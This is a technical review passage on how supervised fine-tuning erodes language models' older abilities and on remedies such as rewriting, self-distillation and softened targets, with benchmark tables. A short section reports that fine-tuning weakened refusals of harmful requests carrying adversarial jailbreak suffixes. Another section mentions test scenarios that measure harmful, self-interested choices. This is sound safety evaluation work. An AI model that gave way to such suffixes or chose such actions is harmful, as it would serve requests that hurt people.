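Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, asked whether a teacher's preference among correct wordings can cause forgetting by itself. They studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt is a vector x, and one of two answers is right, depending on which side of a fixed boundary x lies. The model can express each answer in M ways, such as "yes" and "correct" for one and "no" and "wrong" for the other. It scores each wording a as wₐ · x and picks the wording with the highest score.

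They split each wording's weights into two parts:

wₐ = α + βₐ.

The meaning part, α, is the average score over all wordings of the same answer, and the style part, βₐ, is how far a particular wording's score differs from that average. A strong style preference can outweigh the meaning. For example, suppose that "yes" is right and that "yes" and "correct" both score 1, while "no" scores 1.5 and "wrong" scores −1.5. The model then outputs "no", even though the right answer averages 1 and the wrong answer averages 0.

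SFT creates such preferences by copying the teacher's. If the model starts with none, an average SFT step changes βₐ by

(η/2)(ρₐ − 1/M)μ,

plus a component along the direction that separates the two answers. Here η is the learning rate, ρₐ is how often the teacher uses wording a when that answer is right, and μ is the average prompt of the new task. The model therefore links the teacher's favourite wording to whatever the new prompts have in common. An old prompt with the same features raises that wording's score too, even when its meaning is wrong. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference never develops one.

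In one simulation, the teacher used one wording of the first answer 99% of the time, and both wordings of the second equally often. The model began with perfect accuracy on both the old and new tasks. During SFT, its error rate rose to 13.4% on the old task and 19.4% on the new one, while reinforcement learning caused no errors. With much longer SFT, the error rates fell to 1.25% and 1.81%. Liang and colleagues prove that both approach zero if the steps are small enough. The style preference remains, but the meaning part grows to outweigh it.

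Two controls support this account. In the versions that averaged over many prompts, the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning disappeared when the teacher used all wordings equally or when the new prompts averaged to zero. With only 25 training prompts per task, SFT still did worse, because sampling individual words adds random preferences. Reinforcement learning also adds some of these when it samples only a few answers per prompt.

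This damage can start without any very surprising token, since the initial model in the simulation gave every correct wording a probability of at least 0.25. But the mechanism differs from the one proposed for off-model SFT. In the simulation, a preferred word displaces the right answer in a single step, while a language model may go wrong over hundreds of steps of unfamiliar reasoning. The simulated model also has no hidden layers and writes only one token, so the result shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how often it does in practice.

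### Mixing in self-written dialogues

*Talking to Yourself* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the damage to style. In its experiments, each model writes its own questions and answers before fine-tuning. The model is then trained on 10,000 examples of the new tasks (question answering, question generation, sentiment analysis, summarization and translation) mixed with an equal number of these dialogues. Nobody filters the dialogues or chooses their topics to match the abilities that fine-tuning might damage.

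They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on five general benchmarks, using both LoRA and full training. In all 50 comparisons, adding the dialogues gave a score at least as high as training on the tasks alone. These are the GSM8K scores after LoRA training:

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| New tasks only | 65.6 | 77.7 |
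| New tasks and UltraChat, a public set of dialogues | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| New tasks and the model's own dialogues | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| The same, without maths, logic or code | 73.7 | 82.3 |

The last row shows that the dialogues did not work by giving the models practice in maths. Only about 5% of Llama's dialogues and 11% of Qwen's involved maths, logic or code, and removing them changed almost nothing.

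Llama's score on the GSM8K test problems stayed almost flat throughout training when Sun and colleagues mixed in dialogues it had written itself. When they instead mixed in GSM8K's own training problems, which exercise the tested skill but are written in someone else's style, the score fell sharply, then slowly rose, and had still not fully recovered after 240 steps.

The dialogues reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Llama 2 7B's IFEval score fell from 44.6 to 0.7 after full training on the new tasks alone, and to 25.1 when the training mix included its own dialogues.

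Sun and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B dialogues that other models had written:

| Who wrote the dialogues | GSM8K score of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B itself | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 |
| No dialogues | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.3 |

Qwen is better than Llama 3 8B at these problems, but its dialogues did more harm than good. Llama 3 70B's dialogues worked almost as well as the student's own, which makes sense if models of the same generation write alike. However, the dialogues differed in topic and quality as well as style, because each model wrote both the questions and the answers. The Llama 2 models also needed a different prompt, which asked for questions about everyday life.

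The theory in *Talking to Yourself* is weaker than the experiments. It assumes that the gradient splits neatly into a style part and a meaning part, and that self-written text adds nothing to the style part. Under these assumptions, making half the data self-written halves the push towards the new style in each update. But the mixture also doubled the amount of data at the same number of epochs, so training took twice as many updates and the total push should have been about the same. A better explanation may be that replay pulls the model back towards the original.

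### Fitting the masking results to the style explanation

The student's loss on a teacher's text is the sum of the teacher's entropy and the KL divergence between teacher and student. The student can learn only from the KL divergence, because training can't remove the surprise due to the teacher's entropy. This mostly explains why surprising number lists can be harmless even though masking surprising tokens reduced forgetting in earlier experiments.

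Suppose a teacher and a student both pick three-digit numbers from 1,000 possibilities with equal probability. The loss is ln 1000, or about 6.9 per number, but the divergence is zero and the gradients cancel on average. If the teacher instead always begins a step with "Therefore", to which the student gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, but all of it is divergence, and every example pushes the student in the same direction. Real models don't pick numbers evenly, so the student does learn something from the lists, though probably little that matters for reasoning.

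Perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how much a teacher's style differs from the student's. But masking improbable tokens in ordinary answers removes many of the words that carry the style, and the student can't pick up habits from tokens it doesn't train on. The style explanation also fits confident conflicts, which arise where the student strongly expects its own usual word and the teacher uses another. Both explanations predict the masking results, so those results can't show which is right. Sun and colleagues even use the extra loss on the new text as their proxy for a mismatch in style.

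The pirate test is harder to reconcile with masking, because pirate speech should contain many confident conflicts. Perhaps the model could already reason while talking like a pirate, and training only had to switch that behaviour on. If so, confident conflicts would be harmful mainly when they teach the model a style it can't use well.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on replies rewritten by Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its GPQA score, while using a larger Qwen model's rewrites of the same replies preserved the score about as well as using the small model's own. This suggests that the teacher's similarity to the student matters more than its strength, but text from a similar model is also less surprising to the student. A test that better separates style from surprise would mask only the teacher's connecting phrases and formatting in one run, and an equal number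 of equally improbable content words in another.

The training settings matter too, as they did in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general abilities.

### Bringing the abilities back

The May 2026 study tried four ways of recovering the lost maths scores, mostly with students trained on Llama 8B's replies.

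- **Training on former outputs.** The researchers trained the damaged students on a small number of chat replies that the same models had written before the damage. The replies had nothing to do with the maths tests, yet they usually restored the original scores quickly. After full-weight training, Qwen recovered completely but Llama 70B did not.
- **Prefilled openings.** They gave a damaged Qwen model the first part of an answer by the original Qwen and let it continue. A good opening helps any model by solving part of the problem, so they gave the same openings to Llama models. The damaged Qwen improved much faster as the openings got longer.
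- **Many samples.** They let the original and damaged versions of Qwen 30B make up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose, but did not close.
- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO on olympiad problems restored some students and not others. The researchers suspect that better settings would have recovered more.

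Prefilling is the best evidence for the style explanation, because it changes the text the model continues from without changing the weights. Training on the model's former outputs is weaker evidence, because it restores the old style but also pulls the model back towards its original state in other ways. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* reports a related case, in which models trained on repeated solutions regained their mathematical ability after training that taught only a format.

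Lu restored instruction following in a Qwen3-8B model that had learned from a company's internal documents. The training data combined the documents with chat replies by the original Qwen3-8B, because training on documents alone did severe damage. These replies protected the model's chat abilities better than replies by the larger Qwen3-32B, but no mixture kept the original score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Lu then used the original model as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

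| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval. The score on the documents also rose by five points, although this stage contained nothing about them. If the rise is more than noise, the model had already learned some of this material from the documents but couldn't use it because it followed instructions poorly. Lu did not report the same repair for the model trained on documents alone, which had lost 40 points.

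Lu suggests alternating between learning new material and restoring old behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that this requires a second stage of training, which their self-distillation method avoids.

Recovery can also undo what the model has just learned. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a Qwen3-32B model trained on Claude Opus's text to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence. They measured the effect by how rarely the model chose harmful, self-interested actions in test scenarios. Training it afterwards on its own ordinary replies restored its GPQA score but, at the worst point, erased 88% of the change in behaviour. A version that had first trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39% of the change. Each figure comes from a single run.

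Mixing the model's own replies into the training data from the start worked better, recovering most of the GPQA score while keeping the new behaviour. Sonnet's replies to the same prompts did not restore the score, so the benefit came from using the model's own replies rather than from the extra training.

Lu's model kept its new facts during recovery, while this one lost much of its new behaviour. This may be partly because ordinary chat replies rarely contradict facts about a company's documents but do show the model answering without the new philosophy. The two recovery methods also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

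### Lost abilities and unused ones

A few chat replies can't teach a model olympiad mathematics. If its scores recover after training on them, the model must have kept the knowledge but used it less readily while its scores were low. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that most forgetting appears on tests where the model has to write out its answer.

The results with many samples limit this conclusion. Suppose training cuts a model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 10%. The model will still almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts. If the rate falls to 1%, it has only a 47% chance. A gap that remains after 64 attempts therefore means that right answers to some problems had become very rare, and the ability may have been partly lost. The incomplete recovery of Llama 70B after full-weight training also suggests partial loss.

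A model without room for both old and new knowledge must permanently lose some of it. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting that even replaying old data can't prevent. This matters more when training on many new facts than on a few thousand chat replies, which contain little that a model doesn't already know.

*HyperRepair* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights frozen and adds a separate pathway to recover general abilities, with a gate that can switch the pathway off. This avoids overwriting what the model has just learned.

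Whether a missing ability is lost or just unused makes no difference to users, but it matters to developers because an unused ability takes little training to restore. They can check for one by giving the fine-tuned model the openings of answers it wrote before fine-tuning, or by sampling many answers to each problem. If its scores recover, a short training run on its earlier outputs is worth trying before repeating the original training, as long as developers also test whether the new skill survives.

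## How can a correction be put in the model's own words?

Developers can show a model the reference answer, have it answer again in its own words, and then train it on the new answer without the reference in the prompt. This usually preserves older abilities better than training on the reference. Other methods mix some of the model's original predictions into every training target, or train the model to match a copy of itself that can see the reference. All of these methods can lose part of the correction, because the model was unlikely to write the new information on its own.

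The methods differ in the text they train on and in the target they set at each token:

| Method | Training text | Target at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The model's restatement of the reference | The token in the restatement |
| Keep or re-solve | The model's own correct answer if it finds one, otherwise a restatement | The token in that answer |
| Token mixing | Text the model writes with the reference sometimes in view and sometimes hidden | The token in that text |
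| Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation | The current model's unaided answer | The distribution of a copy that sees the reference |
| Blended targets | The reference | A distribution that favours the reference's token but keeps some alternatives |

### Rewriting the reference

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat each training instruction with its reference answer, and asked it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. They then checked the responses with a simple filter. For maths problems, they kept the original reference if the response reached a different final answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the new dataset with the ordinary SFT loss, using LoRA.

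| Training data | Target | Tool calls | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool calls | Reference | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Tool calls | Rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Reference | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | Rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| Programming | Reference | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Programming | Rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

Training on rewritten tool calls taught the model slightly more than training on the references and eliminated almost all the forgetting. The apparent improvement on HumanEval, from 13.4% to 15.2%, means little because it amounts to three of the test's 164 Python problems. Rewriting did not always prevent forgetting, since the model still lost more than half of its score on tool calls after training on rewritten programming examples.

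Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Yang and colleagues sent the models harmful requests with suffixes designed to defeat their safety training, and counted the safe replies by keyword. They also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' ordinary replies to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | Safe replies, reference | Safe replies, rewritten | Preferred, reference | Preferred, rewritten |
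|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| GSM8K | 54.8% | 65.6% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Alpaca | 52.7% | 86.2% | 27.6% | 65.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 26.5% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 61.6% |

Rewriting the GSM8K solutions fully restored the preference score but recovered only about a third of the lost safety. The original solutions are terse, so training on them probably lowered the preference score by making the model's replies too short, which fuller solutions would fix. Neither the original nor the rewritten solutions contain refusals, so rewriting could only indirectly help the model keep refusing harmful requests.

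### Keep, re-solve or fall back

A model doesn't need a reference for problems it can already solve. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore built their training set in three stages:

1. The model tries each problem ten times without help. If any attempt is correct, one correct attempt, chosen at random, becomes the target.
2. If all ten fail, the model sees the reference solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to learn from the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. Again, one correct attempt becomes the target.
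3. If those attempts fail too, the target is the reference.

They applied this to about 48,000 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of them unaided and another 24% when shown the reference solution. For the remaining 16%, the reference solution itself was the target. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%.

The re-solved answers were only a little closer to the model's own writing than the references were. On problems that Qwen could solve unaided, replacing the reference with Qwen's own answer raised the average log-probability of a whole answer from −184 to −83. On problems it had to re-solve, the average rose only from −281 to −259. The pattern was the same for Llama, with rises of 65 on the first group and 38 on the second. These totals depend on length as well as wording, but they suggest that restating helps least on the problems where the model has most to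 learn.

Zhao and colleagues also trained both models with DFT's token weights. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on references | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT on the three-stage data | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| DFT on references | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT on the three-stage data | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Training Qwen with DFT on only its unaided answers gave a score of 38.8, training on only the re-solved answers gave 38.4, and training on both gave 42.0. So the re-solved answers were useful despite their low probability. The benchmark answers were sampled at temperature 1, which favours DFT. The benchmarks also covered only maths, so they don't measure how well the model kept its other abilities.

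Both of these methods use a fixed prompt to get a restatement. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train LoRA weights for rewriting, aiming for rewrites that keep the expert's knowledge, resemble the model's normal answers and remain varied.

### Mixing tokens from two versions of the prompt

*MIXSD* (2026) builds each target one token at a time. At each position, the model makes two predictions from the same prefix, one with the reference in its prompt and one without. The program takes the token from the unaided prediction with probability λ, and otherwise from the one that used the reference. It adds this token to the prefix and repeats. With λ = 0, this is the same as rewriting. If the finished answer is wrong, the program tries again up to ten times and then discards the example.

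In the main experiment, three Qwen3 models were taught a set of invented facts. Recall is the percentage of these facts a model could later state unaided. The other score is an average over five benchmarks in maths, programming and general knowledge.

| Target | 1.7B recall | 1.7B other | 4B recall | 4B other | 8B recall | 8B other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 72.2 |
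| Reference (SFT) | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 43.2 | 100 | 46.1 |
| λ = 0 | 96 | 8.6 | 99 | 76.4 | 100 | 66.7 |
| λ = 0.3 | 100 | 39.9 | 94 | 74.3 | 99 | 70.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 72.4 |
| λ = 0.7 | 71 | 36.1 | 85 | 79.9 | 73 | 70.8 |

For the two larger models, rewriting alone prevented most of the forgetting, and mixing added a few points. The smallest model forgot more after training on pure rewrites than after SFT on the references, and only mixing helped it.

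The two training methods also led to different kinds of wrong answers. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's errors on MMLU mentioned invented names from the training data, and nearly all the rest gave an answer with no reasoning. After training on mixed targets, at least 71% of the errors were ordinary failed attempts at the question, much like the original model's.

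*MIXSD* attributes the improvement to more probable targets. Tokens to which the original model gave a probability below 0.034% made up 27% to 42% of the reference answers, but only about 3% to 8% of the mixed targets at λ = 0.3. However, for the 8-billion-parameter model and the smaller set of facts, the number of such tokens fell only from 1,027 to 959, and for the 4-billion-parameter model it rose from 572 to 1,492. Their share fell because the mixed answers were longer, about seven times as long for the 8-billion-parameter model. So the method mostly surrounds the surprising tokens with familiar text. If the loss is an average over tokens, each surprising token then contributes less to the update. The familiar text may also protect older abilities, as replay does.

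With λ = 0.3, the 8-billion-parameter model's weights moved further from the original than they did with SFT (a squared L2 distance of 89 versus 62), but the model lost 2 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 26 after SFT. Recall was almost equal (99% and 100%), so this is close to a comparison at equal accuracy, although the researchers chose the learning rate separately for each run.

The direction of movement predicted forgetting better. The paper measures it with

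R = [Σ Fᵢ(Δθᵢ)² / Σ(Δθᵢ)²] / (average Fᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher information for weight i. R is above 1 when the changes are concentrated in the weights to which the model's outputs are most sensitive. Across about 40 checkpoints for each model size, the correlation between R and forgetting was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, from the smallest model to the largest. For squared distance it was 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. These correlations may be flattering to R, because the researchers estimated the Fisher information on examples from the same five benchmarks that they used to measure forgetting. There were also exceptions. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned invented arithmetic operations, R was higher with λ = 0.3 than with SFT (1.39 against 1.25), yet the model forgot less than a third as much.

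### Learning from a copy that has seen the demonstration

The methods so far fix the target text before training. In the on-policy self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, the student instead answers each prompt x unaided throughout training, and a copy that also sees a demonstration c supplies the targets. (They call this Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT, which is also the name that Yang and colleagues gave to their rewriting method.) The objective is to minimize the reverse KL divergence

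D(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)),

where only the first distribution, the student's, receives gradients. In practice they found that forward KL worked better when they computed it over the whole vocabulary at each token of the student's answer. The copy's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, because a frozen copy gave worse results and an exact copy made training unstable.

The reverse KL version is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

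log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x),

which is positive for tokens that the demonstration makes more likely. Suppose that seeing a solution to the apple problem raises the probability of 42 from 0.05 to 0.9 and lowers that of 52 from 0.95 to 0.1. The student would then get a reward of about 2.9 for writing 42 and −2.3 for writing 52. A phrase such as "The answer is", whose probability hardly changes, would get a reward near zero.

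This works only if the copy is both correct and close to the student. On the tool-calling tasks, the demonstration raised the model's success rate to 100%. The copy's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on three skills separately and tested its older abilities on six general benchmarks, where the original model averaged 65.5:

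| Method | Chemistry | Older | Tool use | Older | Medicine | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair by distillation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation did best on every new skill, and its average score on other tasks fell by at most one point. Results from Joshi and colleagues suggest that this comparison probably exaggerates the forgetting after SFT, because each method's settings were chosen only by its score on the new task.

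In a harder test, one model learned all three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, it improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones. With SFT, its performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next.

The method can also adapt a reasoning model to data that contain no reasoning. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions before training. SFT on demonstrations without reasoning lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its answers by 29%. Self-distillation instead raised the score to 43.7% and shortened the answers by only 9%, because the copy still reasoned as usual when shown a demonstration.

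These results depend on how well the model can use a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Versions that used less computation, by training on answers generated in advance by the copy given the demonstrations, did better on tool use than SFT on the demonstrations but worse than the full method.

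The student can also pick up habits that make sense only with the demonstration in view. It sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. It was also hard to use the method to turn a model that didn't write out its reasoning into one that did.

### Softening the reference

The last approach keeps the reference as the training text but replaces its one-hot targets with distributions. The model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

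In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) also show the reference to a copy of the model and ask the copy to repeat it. They train the student to match the copy's whole distribution at each token, using forward KL. The copy can be certain about a fact and still give some probability to another wording, such as "mass" for "weight".

They compared this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues on questions about recent news, which the models could almost never answer before training. The general score is an average over five benchmarks.

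| Model | SFT, news | SFT, general | Softened, news | Softened, general | Student-written, news | Student-written, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.8 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 57.9 | 10.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.5 | 54.7 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 7.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 60.5 | 45.8 | 61.9 | 5.8 | 65.1 |

Training on softened targets taught the student about as much as SFT did, and the student retained about as much or slightly more. When the student wrote the text, it learned little, so its better retention is of little use. Zhu and colleagues argue that a student that knows nothing about a topic writes mostly wrong answers, and that the copy gives poor guidance on them.

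This seems to contradict an earlier result. Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach a model about natural disasters from 2025. The model got every detail right in 89% of answers, compared with 80% for SFT, and scored 98% against 80% on questions that relied on the new facts indirectly. But in that test the copy saw a whole article as well as the answer. The score fell to 75% with the article alone and was lower still with the answer alone. In the news experiment the copy saw only the answer, which may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also gave all three methods the same learning rate, which may not have suited self-distillation.

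The retention gains from softened targets were probably small because the student still put most of its probability on one token. On tokens in the tool-use data where the copy's prediction was uncertain, the original model gave the reference's token an average probability of 0.10, compared with 0.55 for the copy, 0.86 for the model trained with softened targets and 0.94 for the SFT model. The share of probability on the original model's preferred alternatives fell from 88% to 10% with softened targets and to 5% after SFT.

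Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, control this certainty directly. They ask that the reference's token y get at least some minimum probability τ, and choose the distribution closest to the original model that meets this condition. If the original model gave y a probability p below τ, the target is

a × (one-hot target) + (1 − a) × (original model's distribution), where a = (τ − p)/(1 − p).

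If the token's probability p is already above τ, the target is the original distribution. If p is below τ, for example p = 0.1 with τ = 0.7, then a is 2/3. The token's probability rises to 0.7, and the alternatives keep their relative proportions.

Unlike the token weights used in DFT and InfoSFT, SoFT gives the most weight to the least likely tokens and pulls the model back towards its original predictions if training moves them elsewhere. The researchers adjust τ for each text so that the initial gradient on the reference's tokens is a chosen fraction of SFT's. They call this fraction the gradient budget, and set it between 0.15 and 0.8 for different subjects by testing on held-out data.

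Each of three models learned from several teachers at once. The scores below are geometric means over eight benchmarks, four close to the training data and four further from it. A problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

| Training data and model | Original | SFT | DFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.8 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
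| Tools and agents, Qwen3 8B | 30.1 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 36.9 |

SoFT's output drift (in KL divergence) on held-out reference text was about a tenth of SFT's. SoFT keeps the original predictions in its targets on this kind of text, so the low drift largely follows from how the targets are made. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but all eight benchmarks cover the trained subjects and don't test unrelated abilities. SoFT learned less than SFT where the new skill was furthest from what the model could already do. On a set of command-line tasks, SFT raised the score from 7.3% to 16.0%, and SoFT raised it to 9.3%.

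### The apple problem under two methods

As before, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to 52 and 0.05 to 42 after "60 − 18 =", and it assigns a low probability to six of the teacher's 17 tokens.

With keep or re-solve, the model first makes ten unaided attempts. If 42 is the only difficulty, all ten fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The model then sees the teacher's answer, "Writing r for the remaining stock, r = 5 · 12 − 18 = 42", and tries again. Ideally, it writes the minimally corrected answer, "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 18 = 42. The answer is 42." The total loss on the target falls from 18.5 to 3.8 because almost all the loss from the teacher's notation is gone. The correction itself, the first 42, accounts for 3.0 of the remaining 3.8.

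SoFT trains directly on the teacher's answer. With τ = 0.7, it gives the same target probability of 0.7 to all six surprising tokens, which are the correction and five tokens of notation and phrasing. The other 11 tokens keep their original distributions. The correction is at the last number, where the target is 0.7 for 42 and 0.3 for 52.

Rewriting the answer first matters when the gradient budget is small. Without rewriting, a budget of 0.3 gives a τ of about 0.36 for this answer, so the target assigns 42 a probability of 0.36 and 52 a probability of 0.64. A model that matched the target exactly would still get the problem wrong most of the time. If the training text is the minimally corrected answer, the same budget gives τ = 0.575 and 42 becomes the more likely number, because the budget goes to the correction instead of the phrasing. Nobody appears to have tested rewriting together with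 a gradient budget.

### How a restatement can lose the correction

Staying close to the model's own predictions can leave out what it was supposed to learn. When *MIXSD* taught invented arithmetic operations to the 8-billion-parameter model, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 cut accuracy on those operations from 89% to 52%. On a set of difficult factual questions, the 4-billion-parameter model learned 18.8% of the answers with SFT and 10.5% with λ = 0.3. With λ = 0.3 it kept far more of its other abilities (an average score of 76.2, against 26.6 with SFT), but perhaps partly because it learned less. Discarding examples after ten failed tries also removes the facts that are hardest for the model to express.

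Filters can also let errors through. A check that compares only final answers would accept "60 − 18 = 52. The answer is 42." A model can also give a correct answer that isn't its own work. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave Qwen3 models worked solutions to problems the models had failed 12 times. The models then got between 41% and 64% right. But of the responses the researchers confirmed as improvements, a third closely copied the supplied solution, and fewer than half made sense without it.

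*Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much success depends on steps the model would never take unaided. The study used 197 problems that a trained Qwen3-8B had failed in all 64 attempts. For each failed attempt, the model compared its work with the reference solution and wrote a diagnosis that left out the answer. It then continued from partway through the attempt, with the diagnosis in view. About 69% of these continuations were correct, but they contained an average of 25 phrases each that gave away the hidden guidance.

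The researchers then restricted the guided model to tokens that the unguided model gave a probability above 0.02. The giveaway phrases almost disappeared, and the success rate fell to 5.7%. Under this rule, the model could still correct 52 to 42 in the apple problem, but probably not if the unguided model had given 42 a probability of 0.01.

Repeating the diagnosis for up to four rounds recovered correct answers to 147 of the 197 problems. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these answers, which it could plausibly have written itself, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Its average score on three maths competitions peaked at 66.8%, compared with 61.9% for reinforcement learning alone. Answers written with access to the full reference solution covered all 197 problems, but the model couldn't plausibly have written them, and training on them gave a peak of only 62.0%.

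### Can the model use the corrections it learns?

A model that reaches a correct answer after a mistake may not have detected the mistake. Qiu and Agarwal cut off wrong solutions just after the first error and had a copy of the model that was given the reference solution continue from there. It reached a valid solution in 75% to 89% of attempts, but when they asked it whether the work so far was correct, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the openings as wrong. It may have solved the problem again from the reference, in which case its predictions would teach the student little about finding errors.

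Their other experiments suggest that the reference adds less to on-policy self-distillation than it seems to. In one comparison, the teacher copy used Qwen3's thinking mode, which adds a long block of reasoning before the answer, and the student didn't. By the end of training, students whose teacher had seen only the problem scored higher on competition maths than students whose teacher had also seen the solution. The difference was 15 points at 4 billion parameters and 9 points at 8 billion. Most of the benefit therefore came from the thinking mode. The thinking mode can't explain how models learned facts about new events, since those had to come from the reference.

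Qiu and Agarwal also ran a small pilot on whether training on verified corrections teaches a model to recover from errors. They used 125 questions for the 4-billion-parameter model and 102 for the 8-billion one. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, marked an error in each wrong solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The Qwen model then wrote a correction, given the instruction and the reference solution. They kept the corrections that were right and made sense on their own, and replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the self-distillation updates with SFT on these corrections.

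The more corrections a model trained on, the better it predicted corrections for questions it hadn't seen. But after 48 updates, models trained on any of the three mixtures recovered from errors less often than models trained with self-distillation alone. Some mixtures gave slightly better results when the model started from the original question, but none did so for both models. Training on corrections alone also lowered the average score on five maths competitions, by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger, compared with no training.

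The test left little room for improvement because the original models already solved 86% to 92% of the held-out questions. There were only 20 or 25 questions for each model, so each question was worth 4 or 5 points. The drop on the competitions is harder to attribute to noise, at least for the smaller model, because a control experiment traced it to the corrections themselves. In training, each correction began just after an error that another model had found, so the training didn't teach the model to find errors itself, which it has to do when solving a problem alone.

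## When does training on self-generated text still cause drift?

Training on self-generated text causes drift when nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, or when the targets come from a copy of the model that behaves differently. Plain SFT on a model's own unedited samples can weaken instruction following. Self-distillation can do far more damage, especially if the teacher copy changes quickly or also provides the targets for long reasoning, or if the model learns several tasks in a row.

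### SFT on a model's unedited samples

The simplest test trains a model on its own answers with no filter, correction or reward. Lu sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to prompts from Tulu 3, at temperature 1 so that the samples followed the model's own probabilities, and then ran SFT on the same model with those answers. The KL divergence between the model and its data was zero at the start, but the IFEval score still fell at every practical learning rate. Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero during training stopped the fall, but the score did not recover.

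When a model trains on its own samples, the expected gradient is zero, but the gradient on a finite batch usually isn't. Suppose the model begins half of its replies with "Sure". Among 100 replies, the number that begin this way typically differs from 50 by about 5, so the average gradient on that word's logit is about 0.05. The update changes the model slightly, so the rest of the dataset, which the model wrote before training, no longer matches its distribution exactly. Lu suggests that this turns training on a model's own samples into off-policy training, and that errors then build up over long texts.

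That can't be the whole explanation, because training on samples from the original model pulls a changed model back towards it on average. Sampling noise in each new batch probably moves the model away again, and a higher learning rate lets it settle further from the original. A declining learning rate reduces the effect of this noise but also weakens the pull back, which may be why the score never recovered.

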